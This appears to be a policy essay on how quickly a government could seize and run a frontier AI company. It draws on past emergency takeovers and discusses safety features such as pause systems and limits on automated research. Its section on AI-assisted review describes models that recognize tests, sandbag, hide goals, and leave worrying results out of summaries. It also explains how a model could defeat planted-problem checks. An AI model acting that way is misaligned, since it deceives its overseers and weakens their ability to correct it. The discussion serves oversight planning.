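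*Starr* would help the government much less against a healthy company. Anthropic had ample cash when it filed to go public, so a court could hardly assume that its shares would have been worthless without federal help. A cheap takeover would be more realistic if investors had already abandoned the company. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) proposed public ownership in that situation. During rapid capability growth, however, the breakthrough that alarmed officials would probably also attract investors, so the government would have to pay a high price.

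## How long have past emergency takeovers taken?

A seized company needs someone to run it from the first day, although its owners can wait years for compensation. Governments have usually taken charge quickly. They took legal control of railroads, banks, factories and a steelworks within a few days of announcing it, and most had a manager in place within a week. They were much slower when they had to replace workers or decide what the company should become.

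The table counts days to legal control from when the government first told the company or the public about the takeover, because it is often unclear when the government privately decided on it. It then counts the days from legal control until somebody was running the company on the new terms.

| Case | Days to legal control | Days to a working manager | Law ready? | Who ran it | Output | End of control |
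|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railroads, 1917 | 2 | 0 | Yes | Treasury secretary, over existing railroad officers | Traffic jams eased by spring | March 1920 |
| North American Aviation, 1941 | 0 | 0 | Doubtful | Army officer, over existing managers | Production resumed | After 23 days |
| Northern Rock, 2008 | 5 | 0 | No | New chairman, existing staff | Lending shrank on purpose | Main bank sold January 2012 |
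| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | 1 | 1 | Yes, for 38 days | New chief executives, under a regulator | Kept buying mortgages | Still in place 17 years later |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | 0 | 3 | Yes | Bank regulator, then a new chief executive | Reopened on Monday | Most of it sold after 17 days |
| British Steel, 2025 | 1 | 2 | No | Interim chief executive, with officials and advisers | Behind plan almost every week | Became full state ownership in July 2026 |
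| Nexperia, 2025 | 0 | About 7, outside China | Yes | Remaining executives and a court-appointed director | Chip shortages | Order suspended after 50 days; court measures continued |

These cases suggest that a government can take legal control in hours or days if it has a statute, a manager and staff who will keep working, but that replacing the organization takes a year or more. A handful of well-known cases can't prove this. The short times in the table also exclude the period before the announcement, which at Northern Rock was five months of indecision.

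### Having the law ready

Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, ran short of funding in September 2007, and customers queued outside its branches to withdraw their savings. The government guaranteed the deposits within days but had no law for taking over a failing bank. The government spent the next five months looking for a private buyer while the Bank of England lent Northern Rock roughly £25 billion. On February 17, 2008, ministers announced that they would nationalize it. Parliament passed a law in three days, and the government took ownership of the bank on February 22.

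That law was still in force in September 2008, when another mortgage lender, Bradford & Bingley, got into trouble. The government took over the company and sold its savings accounts and branches to the Spanish bank Santander in a single weekend. The two lenders were similar enough that already having the law probably explains much of the difference in speed. But the financial crisis had also got much worse by then, and ministers already accepted that a bank might have to be nationalized.

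US Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress on July 13, 2008, for emergency powers to support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and President Bush signed the law 17 days later. Congress could move that fast partly because it had been working for months on a housing bill that already included a new regulator with stronger powers to take control of the two companies. Paulson told senators that if investors knew he had the emergency powers, he might never have to use them, but investors weren't reassured for long. The regulator put both companies into conservatorship on September 6, 38 days after the law passed.

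A law allowing the government to take over an AI company could backfire in the same way. If Congress debated it for a month, the company's researchers, investors and foreign partners would know that a takeover might follow. A company that wanted to avoid one would have weeks to move people or copies of its model weights abroad.

The U.S. government took over the railroads in 1917 before Congress had settled the terms. A clause in a 1916 Army spending law let the president take over transport systems in wartime, and that was enough to begin the takeover. On December 26, 1917, with freight cars jamming the eastern yards and ports, President Wilson issued a proclamation that took effect at noon two days later. Congress didn't settle what the owners would receive, or when they would get the railroads back, until March 21, 1918. The owners mostly put up with those 12 weeks of uncertainty because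 Wilson had promised to ask Congress to guarantee their income. An AI company that opposed a takeover would probably spend such a period fighting it in court.

### People who already knew the work

Wilson put Treasury Secretary William McAdoo in charge of the railroads, but the railroads' own officers kept the trains running. McAdoo could send freight by the most direct route and share locomotives and cars among companies that had been competing for them. Traffic was moving much better by spring, though the end of a terrible winter helped. In May 1918 he replaced the railroad presidents with federal managers, most of whom already worked for the railroads. The government lost more than $1 billion running the railroads before returning them in March 1920.

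During the Second World War, the U.S. government seized dozens of plants, usually over labor disputes. In June 1941, a strike stopped aircraft production at North American Aviation in Inglewood, California. President Roosevelt ordered the Army to take over the plant on June 9. About 2,500 soldiers cleared the pickets, and most of the strikers were soon back at work. The managers had wanted to reopen the plant, so the Army needed little more than an officer there to represent it. The Army returned the plant on July 2.

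Seizures went less smoothly when managers were the ones refusing to cooperate. In 1942, the S. A. Woods Machine Company, a munitions maker in Boston, rejected a ruling from the National War Labor Board. The Army seized its plant that August and kept it for about three years, bringing in another manufacturer when it couldn't get the executives to run the plant on the government's terms. When the government seized the retailer Montgomery Ward in April 1944, two soldiers had to carry its chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his office. The government returned the business within two weeks, then seized Ward's properties in seven cities that December and held them until October 1945.

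A government takeover of an AI company would probably target its management, so these two cases are better guides than North American Aviation. The Army could find another manufacturer that knew how to use S. A. Woods's machines, but the only organizations with similar experience of frontier AI are the seized company's rivals.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which handles failed US banks, was well practiced by the time Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, having closed more than 500 banks since 2008. On Thursday, March 9, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. California's regulator closed the bank the next morning and handed it to the FDIC, which offered employees 45 days of work at one and a half times their pay. On Sunday, officials guaranteed all deposits. The bank reopened on Monday as a temporary institution under Tim Mayopoulos, a former chief executive of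 Fannie Mae, and the FDIC sold most of it two weeks later.

Finance has people like Mayopoulos who have run large institutions and can take over another at short notice. Very few people have run a frontier AI company, and most of them still work for one or have a financial stake in one. Even in finance, some replacements leave quickly. The regulator replaced the heads of both mortgage companies over a weekend, but Freddie Mac's new chief executive, David Moffett, resigned after six months, reportedly frustrated by how little freedom he had.

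### British Steel after the first ten days

British Steel operates Britain's last two working blast furnaces, in Scunthorpe. A furnace that cools down is costly and difficult to restart, so its Chinese owner, Jingye, could have made closure hard to reverse by letting the raw materials run out. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026), officials advised ministers on March 28, 2025, not to intervene. The business department had neither the money nor the legal power to intervene. Three days later, it learned that orders of raw materials were being cancelled or diverted and that stocks were days from their minimum.

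Parliament returned from its Easter break on Saturday, April 12, and passed a law that let the business secretary give instructions to steel companies. Officials and advisers from the accounting firm Ernst & Young reached the site that evening. The government shut Jingye's representatives out of British Steel's premises and accounts, and the company had an interim chief executive by Monday. On April 22, ten days after the law passed, British Steel announced that both furnaces would keep running. On April 25, its stock of iron ore pellets was one day away from the minimum, and the next ship didn't arrive until April 30.

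The government was better prepared than the March advice suggests. Officials had considered emergency legislation the previous October. Ernst & Young already knew the business because it had managed British Steel for the state in 2019, between two private owners. The steelworkers also had a strong reason to help, because the alternative was losing their jobs. The permanent workforce grew from 3,683 to 4,052 by the end of January 2026, and some former employees returned.

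None of this fixed the company. Steel production was behind plan almost every week over those nine months, partly because of old equipment and breakdowns. The Treasury approved each transfer separately, and each payment took around three working days. Ministers had hoped to decide on the company's future by the end of July 2025, but they couldn't agree on a price with Jingye, and The Irish Times' *Britain nationalises British Steel in bid to safeguard domestic steelmaking* (2026) reports that no buyer appeared.

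The government eventually needed a second law. It took ownership of British Steel on July 16, 2026, 460 days after taking operating control. It made the transfer outside working hours, before showing Parliament the regulations, and a minister apologized for this the same day. The minister also said that the government still had to appoint a board, according to Hansard's *British Steel* (2026). Jingye said it would take legal action, according to Cassels's *UK nationalizes British Steel, Jingye challenges legality of takeover* (2026).

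By September, a committee of MPs complained that the government had gained time but still had no credible plan for making British Steel cover its own costs. The state had put in £555 million by mid-June, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026). Anthropic pays SpaceX more than that every month for data centers alone, so approving payments one at a time would be a much bigger problem at an AI company.

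Everyone on the site understood the goal of keeping two furnaces hot. The government met it in ten days, then spent more than a year considering what to do with the company. In an AI takeover, officials might face that question almost at once, since keeping the company running as before could be what they were afraid of.

### Nexperia

Nexperia is a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, with more than 12,500 employees. It ships over 110 billion cheap, simple chips a year, many of them for cars. Before the dispute, it made most of its wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) in Europe, then sent them to China, where it cut up and packaged about 70% of its products. The Chinese company Wingtech owned Nexperia, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was Nexperia's chief executive.

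On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had invoked before, against Nexperia. Karremans said that Zhang had been improperly moving money, technology and production assets to a foreign entity. For a year, Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The minister could also block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a European business, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

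The order gave the government a veto but did not put a new manager in place. The next day, members of Nexperia's board asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, to investigate how Zhang was running the business. The court suspended him that day and put Wingtech's shares under an administrator, according to CMS, another law firm. After an emergency hearing on October 7, it provisionally found good reasons to doubt the company's management. Stefan Tilger became interim chief executive, alongside an independent director with the deciding vote. The government insists that it had no part in the court case. Still, the government and court orders together did roughly what a conservatorship does, and they put new people in charge of the head office in about a week.

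The takeover of Nexperia did not secure control of its Chinese operations. Beijing soon restricted exports from Nexperia's sites in China. Caixin's *Nexperia's China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025) reports that on October 18 the Chinese unit told its employees to obey only its local managers and reject instructions from abroad. Head office then stopped sending wafers to the packaging plant in Dongguan. In a letter to customers dated October 29, it blamed the plant's managers for not paying, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia halts wafer supplies to China* (2025).

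Nexperia has also accused its Chinese units of opening unauthorized bank accounts and misappropriating corporate seals, the stamps that make documents binding in China. Wingtech rejects Nexperia's allegations. Whoever was right, the Dutch managers had a parent company's legal authority but no practical way to use it in Dongguan.

Carmakers were soon short of chips that cost a few cents each, and Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico. Karremans, the Dutch minister, had invoked the Goods Availability Act to keep Nexperia's products available in an emergency, but his intervention helped cause the shortage. The main remedy was a trade deal between the United States and China, in which China promised to let the exports resume. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, after 50 days. The Dutch government described the suspension as a "constructive step" in its *Update on invoking Goods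 Availability Act* (2025).

Suspending the order didn't reunite the company, because the court's measures stayed in force. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia* (2026). Nexperia planned to replace the lost packaging capacity at its other sites, but only in phases during 2026. Wingtech's revenue fell 94% in the first half of that year, according to *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

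By the fall, courts in the two countries were working against each other. A court in Dongguan ordered a freeze on about 2.14 billion yuan (roughly $320 million) of assets, and Nexperia's stakes in several Chinese subsidiaries were also frozen, Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) reports. Nexperia demanded $2 billion from Wingtech and others for allegedly building a separate supply chain in China. On November 11 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Meanwhile, the court-appointed officials were looking for new investors. Wingtech says the officials have proposed separating the Chinese business, but the officials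 deny planning to split the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

An American takeover of an AI company could run into the same trouble abroad. Nexperia's European and Chinese halves needed each other, which gave both a reason to bargain. A foreign site with a full copy of a model's weights and enough chips could keep running that model without head office, so it might have less reason to bargain. But head office would still have its own copy, so the site couldn't cut off head office's supply the way Dongguan did. The damage would depend mostly on how much of the company's compute and staff was abroad.

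### Building an organization instead of taking one over

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress decided that federal employees should replace the private guards who screened airline passengers. President Bush signed the law on November 19, 2001, and it gave the new Transportation Security Administration one year to make the change. The agency took over responsibility for screening in February 2002, but the private guards kept doing the work under contract while it hired their replacements. Federal screeners took over their first checkpoint, in Baltimore, at the end of April. The agency met its deadline, with more than 40,000 screeners at over 400 airports.

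Because the Transportation Security Administration hired airport screeners so quickly, its main recruiting contract grew from $104 million to more than $700 million, and in 2003 it had to dismiss over a thousand screeners after late background checks disqualified them. A new screener needed about 100 hours of training. A frontier AI researcher needs more, though a government would need far fewer researchers than screeners.

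The Manhattan Project more closely resembles the work itself. The Army set up an organization for it in the summer of 1942, about six months after the full-scale effort began, and General Groves took charge that September. Within days he secured the highest priority rating for materials, overriding other war production. The Los Alamos laboratory opened the following spring, and the first bomb test came in July 1945, nearly three years after Groves's appointment.

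Most of that time went into solving new scientific problems and building enormous factories, so three years is not a fair estimate of the time needed to build a research organization. Scientists arrived at Los Alamos about six months after its director was chosen. Even that speed depended on existing organizations. Groves hired the chemical company DuPont to build and run the plutonium plants, and many of his scientists came from university groups already working on the problem. A government that wanted its own AI laboratory in a hurry would probably also move whole teams from the companies, as Aschenbrenner imagined. Its speed would then depend on whether those teams agreed to go.

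### Which cases resemble a frontier AI company

Silicon Valley Bank is the closest match to a frontier AI company in how fast it could lose its value. Depositors could withdraw their money by phone, much as key researchers could accept other jobs over a weekend. The government stopped the run by guaranteeing deposits, and it could similarly guarantee researchers' pay. But a bank's assets are mostly loans and bonds that another bank can take over, and Silicon Valley Bank's new managers didn't have to invent anything. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies, were similar in this respect. Their regulator also already had examiners at both, which gave it a much better view of them than any US agency has of a frontier AI company's research.

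The railroads would be a useful comparison if the government wanted to pool several AI companies' chips, because McAdoo did something similar with freight cars. They are a much less useful comparison for research. Train crews, munitions workers and steelworkers, including those at the mills Truman seized in 1952, did the same jobs after a takeover as before it. An outsider could also tell fairly easily whether the trains were arriving or the furnaces were hot.

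Nexperia is the best match for a company whose technology, staff and facilities are spread across countries, but it is a poor match for rapid change. Its chips are simple and customers want the same ones year after year, so its new managers had time to spend 2026 building replacement capacity. An AI company that lost a comparable share of its capacity during rapid capability growth might need to develop a new generation of models before the replacements were ready.

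Only the Manhattan Project involved frontier research. The government chose its leaders and recruited its scientists from the start, so Groves never had to win over the staff of a laboratory that had just been working for someone else.

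## Could government managers keep pace with AI that improves week by week?

A government could probably stop a frontier AI company's research within hours of deciding to. Getting secure control of the company would more likely take weeks, and officials might need months to learn how to make good decisions about its research. They would have that time only if the research actually stopped, because otherwise what they learn one week may be out of date the next.

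### Hours to stop, weeks to secure, months to understand

The technical work of stopping an AI system is relatively easy. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) judges that pausing a single training run in a government-run project would be simple, but that getting the right permissions would slow it down. Anthropic turned Fable 5 off within hours, and OpenAI's newer control system can stop its research agents in 35 seconds. But stopping this quickly requires cooperative employees and working equipment, and OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September.

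Securing a company takes longer because officials have to find problems as well as give orders. After that failure, OpenAI's own engineers needed eleven days to deal with one known gap, and government managers would have to look for unknown ones too. Two to four weeks seems a reasonable guess if the staff are helpful, but without their help officials may never be sure that the weights are secure.

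Good decisions would take longest. Some early ones are simple, such as keeping the agents switched off. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to start working on its successor, or whether to trust a reassuring test result, is much harder. The Fable 5 dispute was only about one filter on one model, yet settling it took 18 days and required Anthropic's own engineers. The Cairo Review describes cloud companies, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvising the decision when it was unclear who had the authority to make it.

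Managers also have to make decisions more often during rapid growth. If research moved ten times as fast, a question they used to face once a month would come up every three days.

### An imagined takeover in March 2027

Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, an AI company's newest model takes over most of the company's research, and progress speeds up sharply. The table shows what might follow in a fast and a slow scenario.

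| Step | Fast version | Slow version |
|---|---|---|
| Officials find out | March 2 | March 19 |
| The president decides on a takeover | March 4 | April 9 |
| The order takes effect and research stops | March 5 | April 26 |
| A court makes its first ruling | March 6 | May 21 |
| A new manager is at work | March 8 | May 10 |
| The weights are reasonably secure | March 15 | May 17 |
| The managers can judge research plans well | June | October or later |

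The dates are invented, but several of the gaps between them come from real cases. In the fast version, the company warns the government within 24 hours, the deadline California sets for the most urgent incidents. The order arrives on a Friday evening, as the Fable 5 letter did, and a new manager is in place by Monday, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank. In the slow version, officials hear about the jump from a worried employee and argue for three weeks. Congress then takes 17 days to pass a takeover law, as it did for the mortgage companies in 2008, and the first court ruling takes nearly four weeks, about as long as in Anthropic's California case. The last row is the least certain, because no outsider has tried to learn this job in an emergency.

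A fast takeover needs a law that authorizes it, a manager chosen in advance and a company willing to report on itself. The United States has no such law, and no manager is known to have been chosen.

In the slow version, the government spends 18 days unaware of the problem, 21 days arguing and 17 days waiting for Congress, so eight weeks pass before anyone stops the research. Faster judges and engineers wouldn't shorten that delay, since their work comes later. An immediate stop order on March 19 would shorten it, but none of the president's existing powers clearly covers internal use by a company's American staff. Officials could still ask the company to stop voluntarily.

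### Multiplying the delay by the pace

If research moves at twice its former pace, the slow version's eight weeks allow as much progress as 16 weeks did before, the same as an eight-week court case would. At ten times the former pace, they allow as much as 80 weeks did, or more than a year and a half. In the fast version, research continues for only four days before the order, which allows as much progress as eight days did before at the lower speed and 40 days at the higher one.

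This assumes a steady pace, but the growth that would alarm a government might still be speeding up. If research began at twice its former pace and that pace doubled every four weeks, eight weeks would produce as much progress as about 35 weeks at the former pace, instead of 16. Two-thirds of that progress would come in the last four weeks, so acting after four weeks instead of eight would avoid it.

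Halting the research stops this count at the company, but rivals may continue. Let *L* be the company's initial lead, measured in weeks of progress at the old pace. The company works at *a* times the old pace for *T* weeks before the halt, a rival works at *b* times the old pace throughout, and the halt lasts *H* weeks. The company's lead at the end is then *L* + (*a* − *b*)*T* − *bH*. The next table uses *L* = 4, *T* = 8 (the slow version's weeks before the order), and *H* = 12.

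| Company's pace before the halt | Rival's pace | Lead when the halt begins | Lead when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 times | 12 weeks | None |
| 2 times | 2 times | 4 weeks | 20 weeks behind |
| 10 times | 2 times | 68 weeks | 44 weeks |
| 10 times | 10 times | 4 weeks | 116 weeks behind |

A company that is far ahead because only it has automated its research can halt for a long time and stay ahead, but not if its rivals have automated theirs too. That is a real possibility when the leading American companies overtake each other within weeks. The government would also have to know the rivals' pace, which is harder to find out than the pace of a company it controls. A rival that had stolen the weights could start close behind, whatever initial lead the calculation gave.

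If the new managers let the research continue, they avoid this loss but have to supervise models that change quickly. At ten times the former pace, a two-week-old briefing leaves out as much progress as once took 20 weeks. Officials might approve an experiment based on a safety test of a model the company had already replaced.

### How fast the growth could become

The twofold figure is close to what METR estimated for Anthropic in the fall of 2026. Forecasts of what might come next vary enormously.

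In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, writing for the research group Forethought, guessed that once AI could do all the work of AI research, there was about a 60% chance that better software alone would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, a company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week by the fall of 2027. At that pace, an eight-week delay would cover eight years of progress.

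Even a takeover on the fast timetable would be far too slow in the most extreme case, where an AI system improves itself to far beyond human ability within hours or minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this possibility speculative but not thoroughly rebutted. A government that took it seriously would need automatic limits in place beforehand.

The main reason to expect slower growth is that some parts of research are hard to speed up. An AI can write the code for an experiment in seconds, but running the experiment may still take days on thousands of chips. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast. Making 80% of the work ten times as fast makes the whole process only about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, the whole process would be only five times as fast. A tenfold speedup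 would require AI to accelerate at least 90% of the work.

How much this matters depends on whether clever researchers can make up for scarce chips. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this question using data on leading AI companies' spending. One version of their model suggested that researchers and compute could largely replace each other, which would allow an explosion. Another version, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, suggested that they could not. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued the same year that AI would change the economy over decades, because organizations adopt new technology slowly. That is good reason to doubt sudden effects on the whole economy, but it applies less to a company that uses its own models as soon as they are ready.

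It seems sensible for officials to prepare for two to ten times the former pace. The slow timetable is a problem at either end of that range, so they wouldn't need the exact figure to recognize it.

### What the US government has to work with

The most senior group now working on AI is the Super Intelligence Force (the SI Force mentioned earlier). President Trump announced it on October 4, 2026, to coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). "Super intelligence" in the name just means AI, since Trump had ordered federal agencies a week earlier to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official correspondence (Riley, 2026, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*).

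Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were also due to serve. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March, advise from outside. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

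A meeting of these people could include most of the officials who would have to agree to a takeover, which might save much of the three weeks of argument in the slow timetable. But they have other jobs, and none of the four leaders comes from AI research, so they couldn't run a laboratory themselves.

The force's charter requires it to plan for AI-enabled threats while preventing overregulation. Trump did not say what powers the force would have when he announced it, according to *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026). The force's report is supposed to recommend better ways for agencies to use powers they already hold, so it may not fill the legal gaps that a takeover would expose. Clayton, the force's chairman, has rejected a coordinated slowdown of AI development and told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". He might therefore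 hesitate to order a long halt while rivals kept working.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending February 12, 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. If AI progressed at ten times its former pace, those 120 days would bring as much progress as more than three years did before. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the members also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

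They have moved faster on reporting. Stan writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) that their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and Michael is to build a system for early warnings of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. If it also covered sudden jumps in research speed, it could save up to 17 days in the slow timetable. But these jumps are harder to recognize than breaches, and companies would have to be willing to report both.

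For technical work, government managers would naturally turn first to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models with the companies' consent. The Cairo Review notes that a Commerce page announcing voluntary evaluations with Google, Microsoft and xAI, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, disappeared soon after it went up. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, for which Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024. Its staff would be valuable for checking a company's safety claims, but an office of that size couldn't direct the company's research.

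The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories have far more people, many already cleared for secret work. They also have some experience with frontier models. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to run one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. But El Capitan, the laboratories' most powerful machine when it opened, uses about 30 megawatts, while Anthropic's agreement with Amazon alone is for up to 5 gigawatts. The laboratories could lend the new managers physicists, engineers and security specialists, but not enough compute to replace what the company rents.

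The intelligence agencies are probably best placed to secure the weights. The National Security Agency's staff specialize in breaking into networks and defending them, and they have used Anthropic's Mythos. A presidential memorandum in June told national security agencies to protect frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* describes the memorandum's call for more technical talent and a plan for secure computing. These requests suggest that the White House thought the government had too little of both.

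All of these agencies have dealt with companies mostly as partners. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the White House unveiled an accord with AI companies in September, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them. That approach gives officials contacts inside the companies and some knowledge of their models, but little practice in managing a company that doesn't want their help.

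### Who would run the company

Putting officials directly in charge would make a halt easiest to enforce, because the person ordering it would have no shares in the company and no career there to protect. But it would be a poor way to direct research, because an official new to the field would have to rely on briefings from employees, who could steer the decision by choosing what to explain.

Keeping the existing executives under state orders would preserve their knowledge of the company. This approach would suit a takeover prompted by an outside threat, such as a foreign attempt to steal the weights. But if the government had acted because it thought the executives were reckless or dishonest, it would still be relying on them for information about the danger. They could also deliberately delay carrying out orders, and officials might not be able to tell this from an ordinary technical problem.

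The third option is for the state to own the laboratory and pay a contractor to run it. The Energy Department knows this arrangement well, since contractors run 16 of its 17 national laboratories. Setting it up normally takes a long time. When the department changed the contractor at Los Alamos, it requested bids in October 2017, chose a winner the following June and completed the handover in November 2018. In an emergency it could skip the competition, but it would still need an organization that understood frontier AI. The quickest choice would be the seized company's own staff, and this option would then be much like the second, apart from the formal arrangements.

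For the first few months, it would probably work best to have the executives propose research while a small government team controlled the encryption keys and could veto any experiment. Any proposal the team didn't answer within a day would be rejected. That rule would stop the company from getting its way by overwhelming the team with requests, but it would also slow useful safety work.

### Safety features that could be ready within weeks

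Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but recommends seven safety features in case it does. The features are designed for a new project and would be harder to add to a seized company. The table gives estimates of how much of each feature a government could install in the first few weeks.

| Feature | Possible within weeks | Likely to take longer |
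|---|---|---|
| Reporting dangers to leaders | Regular reports and an emergency line | Reliable tests for dangerous abilities; new whistleblower protections |
| Pausing research | A duty officer who can stop a run | Evidence that it is safe to restart |
| Independent board | An advisory panel of experts | Binding powers, which need an act of Congress |
| Audit and risk estimates | A small team borrowed from CAISI and outside testers | A special inspector general; trustworthy estimates |
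| Intelligence and crisis planning | Analysts and rough plans | Detailed plans that officials have rehearsed |
| Checking compliance with treaties | A research team | Controls built into chips |
| Limits on automated research | A temporary ban or speed limit | Enough skilled reviewers to relax it |

The pause system is the most useful when time is short. Any member of the technical staff who saw an imminent danger could stop a training run through a designated senior colleague. That colleague would avoid contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have to justify the pause within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The president could order a halt through the same colleague, because data centers cut off from outside networks would have no remote switch.

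Toyota gives factory workers a similar power to stop the production line. At a seized company, an employee who resented the takeover might use that power to disrupt the work. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some risk of sabotage in return for speed and relies on the senior approval to limit that risk. That seems worthwhile during a takeover, since an unnecessary one-hour pause does far less harm than a missed warning.

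The US government could also quickly set up an emergency line to the president. It has had a special system for urgent intelligence since the late 1950s. In the system's first year, the time such messages took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. An AI version would need agreement on what counts as an emergency, or it would carry either constant false alarms or no warnings at all.

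The board would be slower. Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilian technical experts to approve each new stage of a model's development by supermajority. They would require a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the next step is safe. But nobody yet knows how to write a complete one for models far more advanced than today's, so the paper concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. After a takeover, the government might secure the company in two weeks and then wait much longer for good evidence that restarting the research is safe.

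The chip controls, which would let countries check compliance with an agreement to limit AI training, are the furthest from being ready. Hastings-Woodhouse cites one estimate of about 18 months for a convincing prototype and another of several years for development and deployment, so the controls would be irrelevant to the first weeks of a government takeover.

Limits on automated research would matter from the first day. If AI made research 30 times as fast, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours checking it. A company that needed 50 reviewers before would need 1,500. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore recommends a hard limit on how much internal models may speed up the work. With 100 qualified reviewers, the new managers could let research run at only twice its old pace.

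### Asking AI to help supervise AI

The government might avoid that limit by letting AI do much of the reviewing. A model could read every experiment record overnight, compare the company's claims with its data, and draft questions for officials to ask. People would miss a great deal without this help. If the company runs 10,000 experiments a week and ten have serious hidden problems, reviewers who check 200 at random have about an 82% chance of finding none of the ten.

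But the best available model might be the one under investigation. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that models may recognize when they are being tested, deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, or hide their goals. A model that wanted the research to continue could, without lying, leave one worrying result out of a 40-page summary, and busy officials would be unlikely to notice.

Officials could use an older model instead, or one from another company. An older model is less likely to have the newest model's hidden faults, but it may not understand that model's work. A rival's model may be just as capable, but giving it access to the seized company's research would create a security risk and might benefit the rival. Two models trained on similar data could also miss the same problem, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts.

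The new managers could test the reviewing model by adding known problems to the records. If it found 45 out of 50, they would have some idea of how many real ones it might miss. This test works if the model misses problems by mistake, but a model that recognized the planted problems could report all of them and still hide the real ones.

Officials could rely on AI to help them stop research well before they rely on it to help them decide to restart. If a model flags a specific experiment as dangerous, a person can check the record, and a false alarm wastes a few hours. But checking a model's finding that there is nothing to worry about means doing the whole review again. The restart would still have to wait for people who understood the evidence, even if that took the months allowed for in the timetable.

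## Would a takeover be safer than the alternatives?

Even a badly managed takeover could be worthwhile if leaving the company alone were more dangerous. The argument that a takeover would be safer rests on three claims: that the government could slow dangerous research without a domestic rival pulling ahead, that it could protect the model weights better than the company does, and that it would answer to voters. The first claim is plausible if the government controls the whole industry, but much less so if it seizes a single company. The other two depend heavily on how the government runs the company and how much power the president gains.

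### The case for public control

The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman argues bluntly for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published by the news site Zeteo in October 2026. He objects that Anthropic's draft bill would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. He also cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. People outside the companies can't tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to impress investors, and Ackerman thinks either possibility is a reason not to leave the technology with its owners.

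Some readers took the column as a call for a bailout. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, replied that the owners "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it". He called nationalization "a sovereignty question" and proposed using the Defense Production Act. That act no longer lets the president requisition property, and the Constitution requires payment for property the government takes, so his plan would fail in court. But his argument about danger doesn't depend on refusing to pay the owners.

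Other advocates argue from ownership or incentives. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public should own AI because companies built it from humanity's collective work. Schneier and Sanders point out that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to be more trustworthy than the companies before them, but that both companies then gave in to market incentives. If that is right, replacing a reckless chief executive with a cautious one wouldn't be enough.

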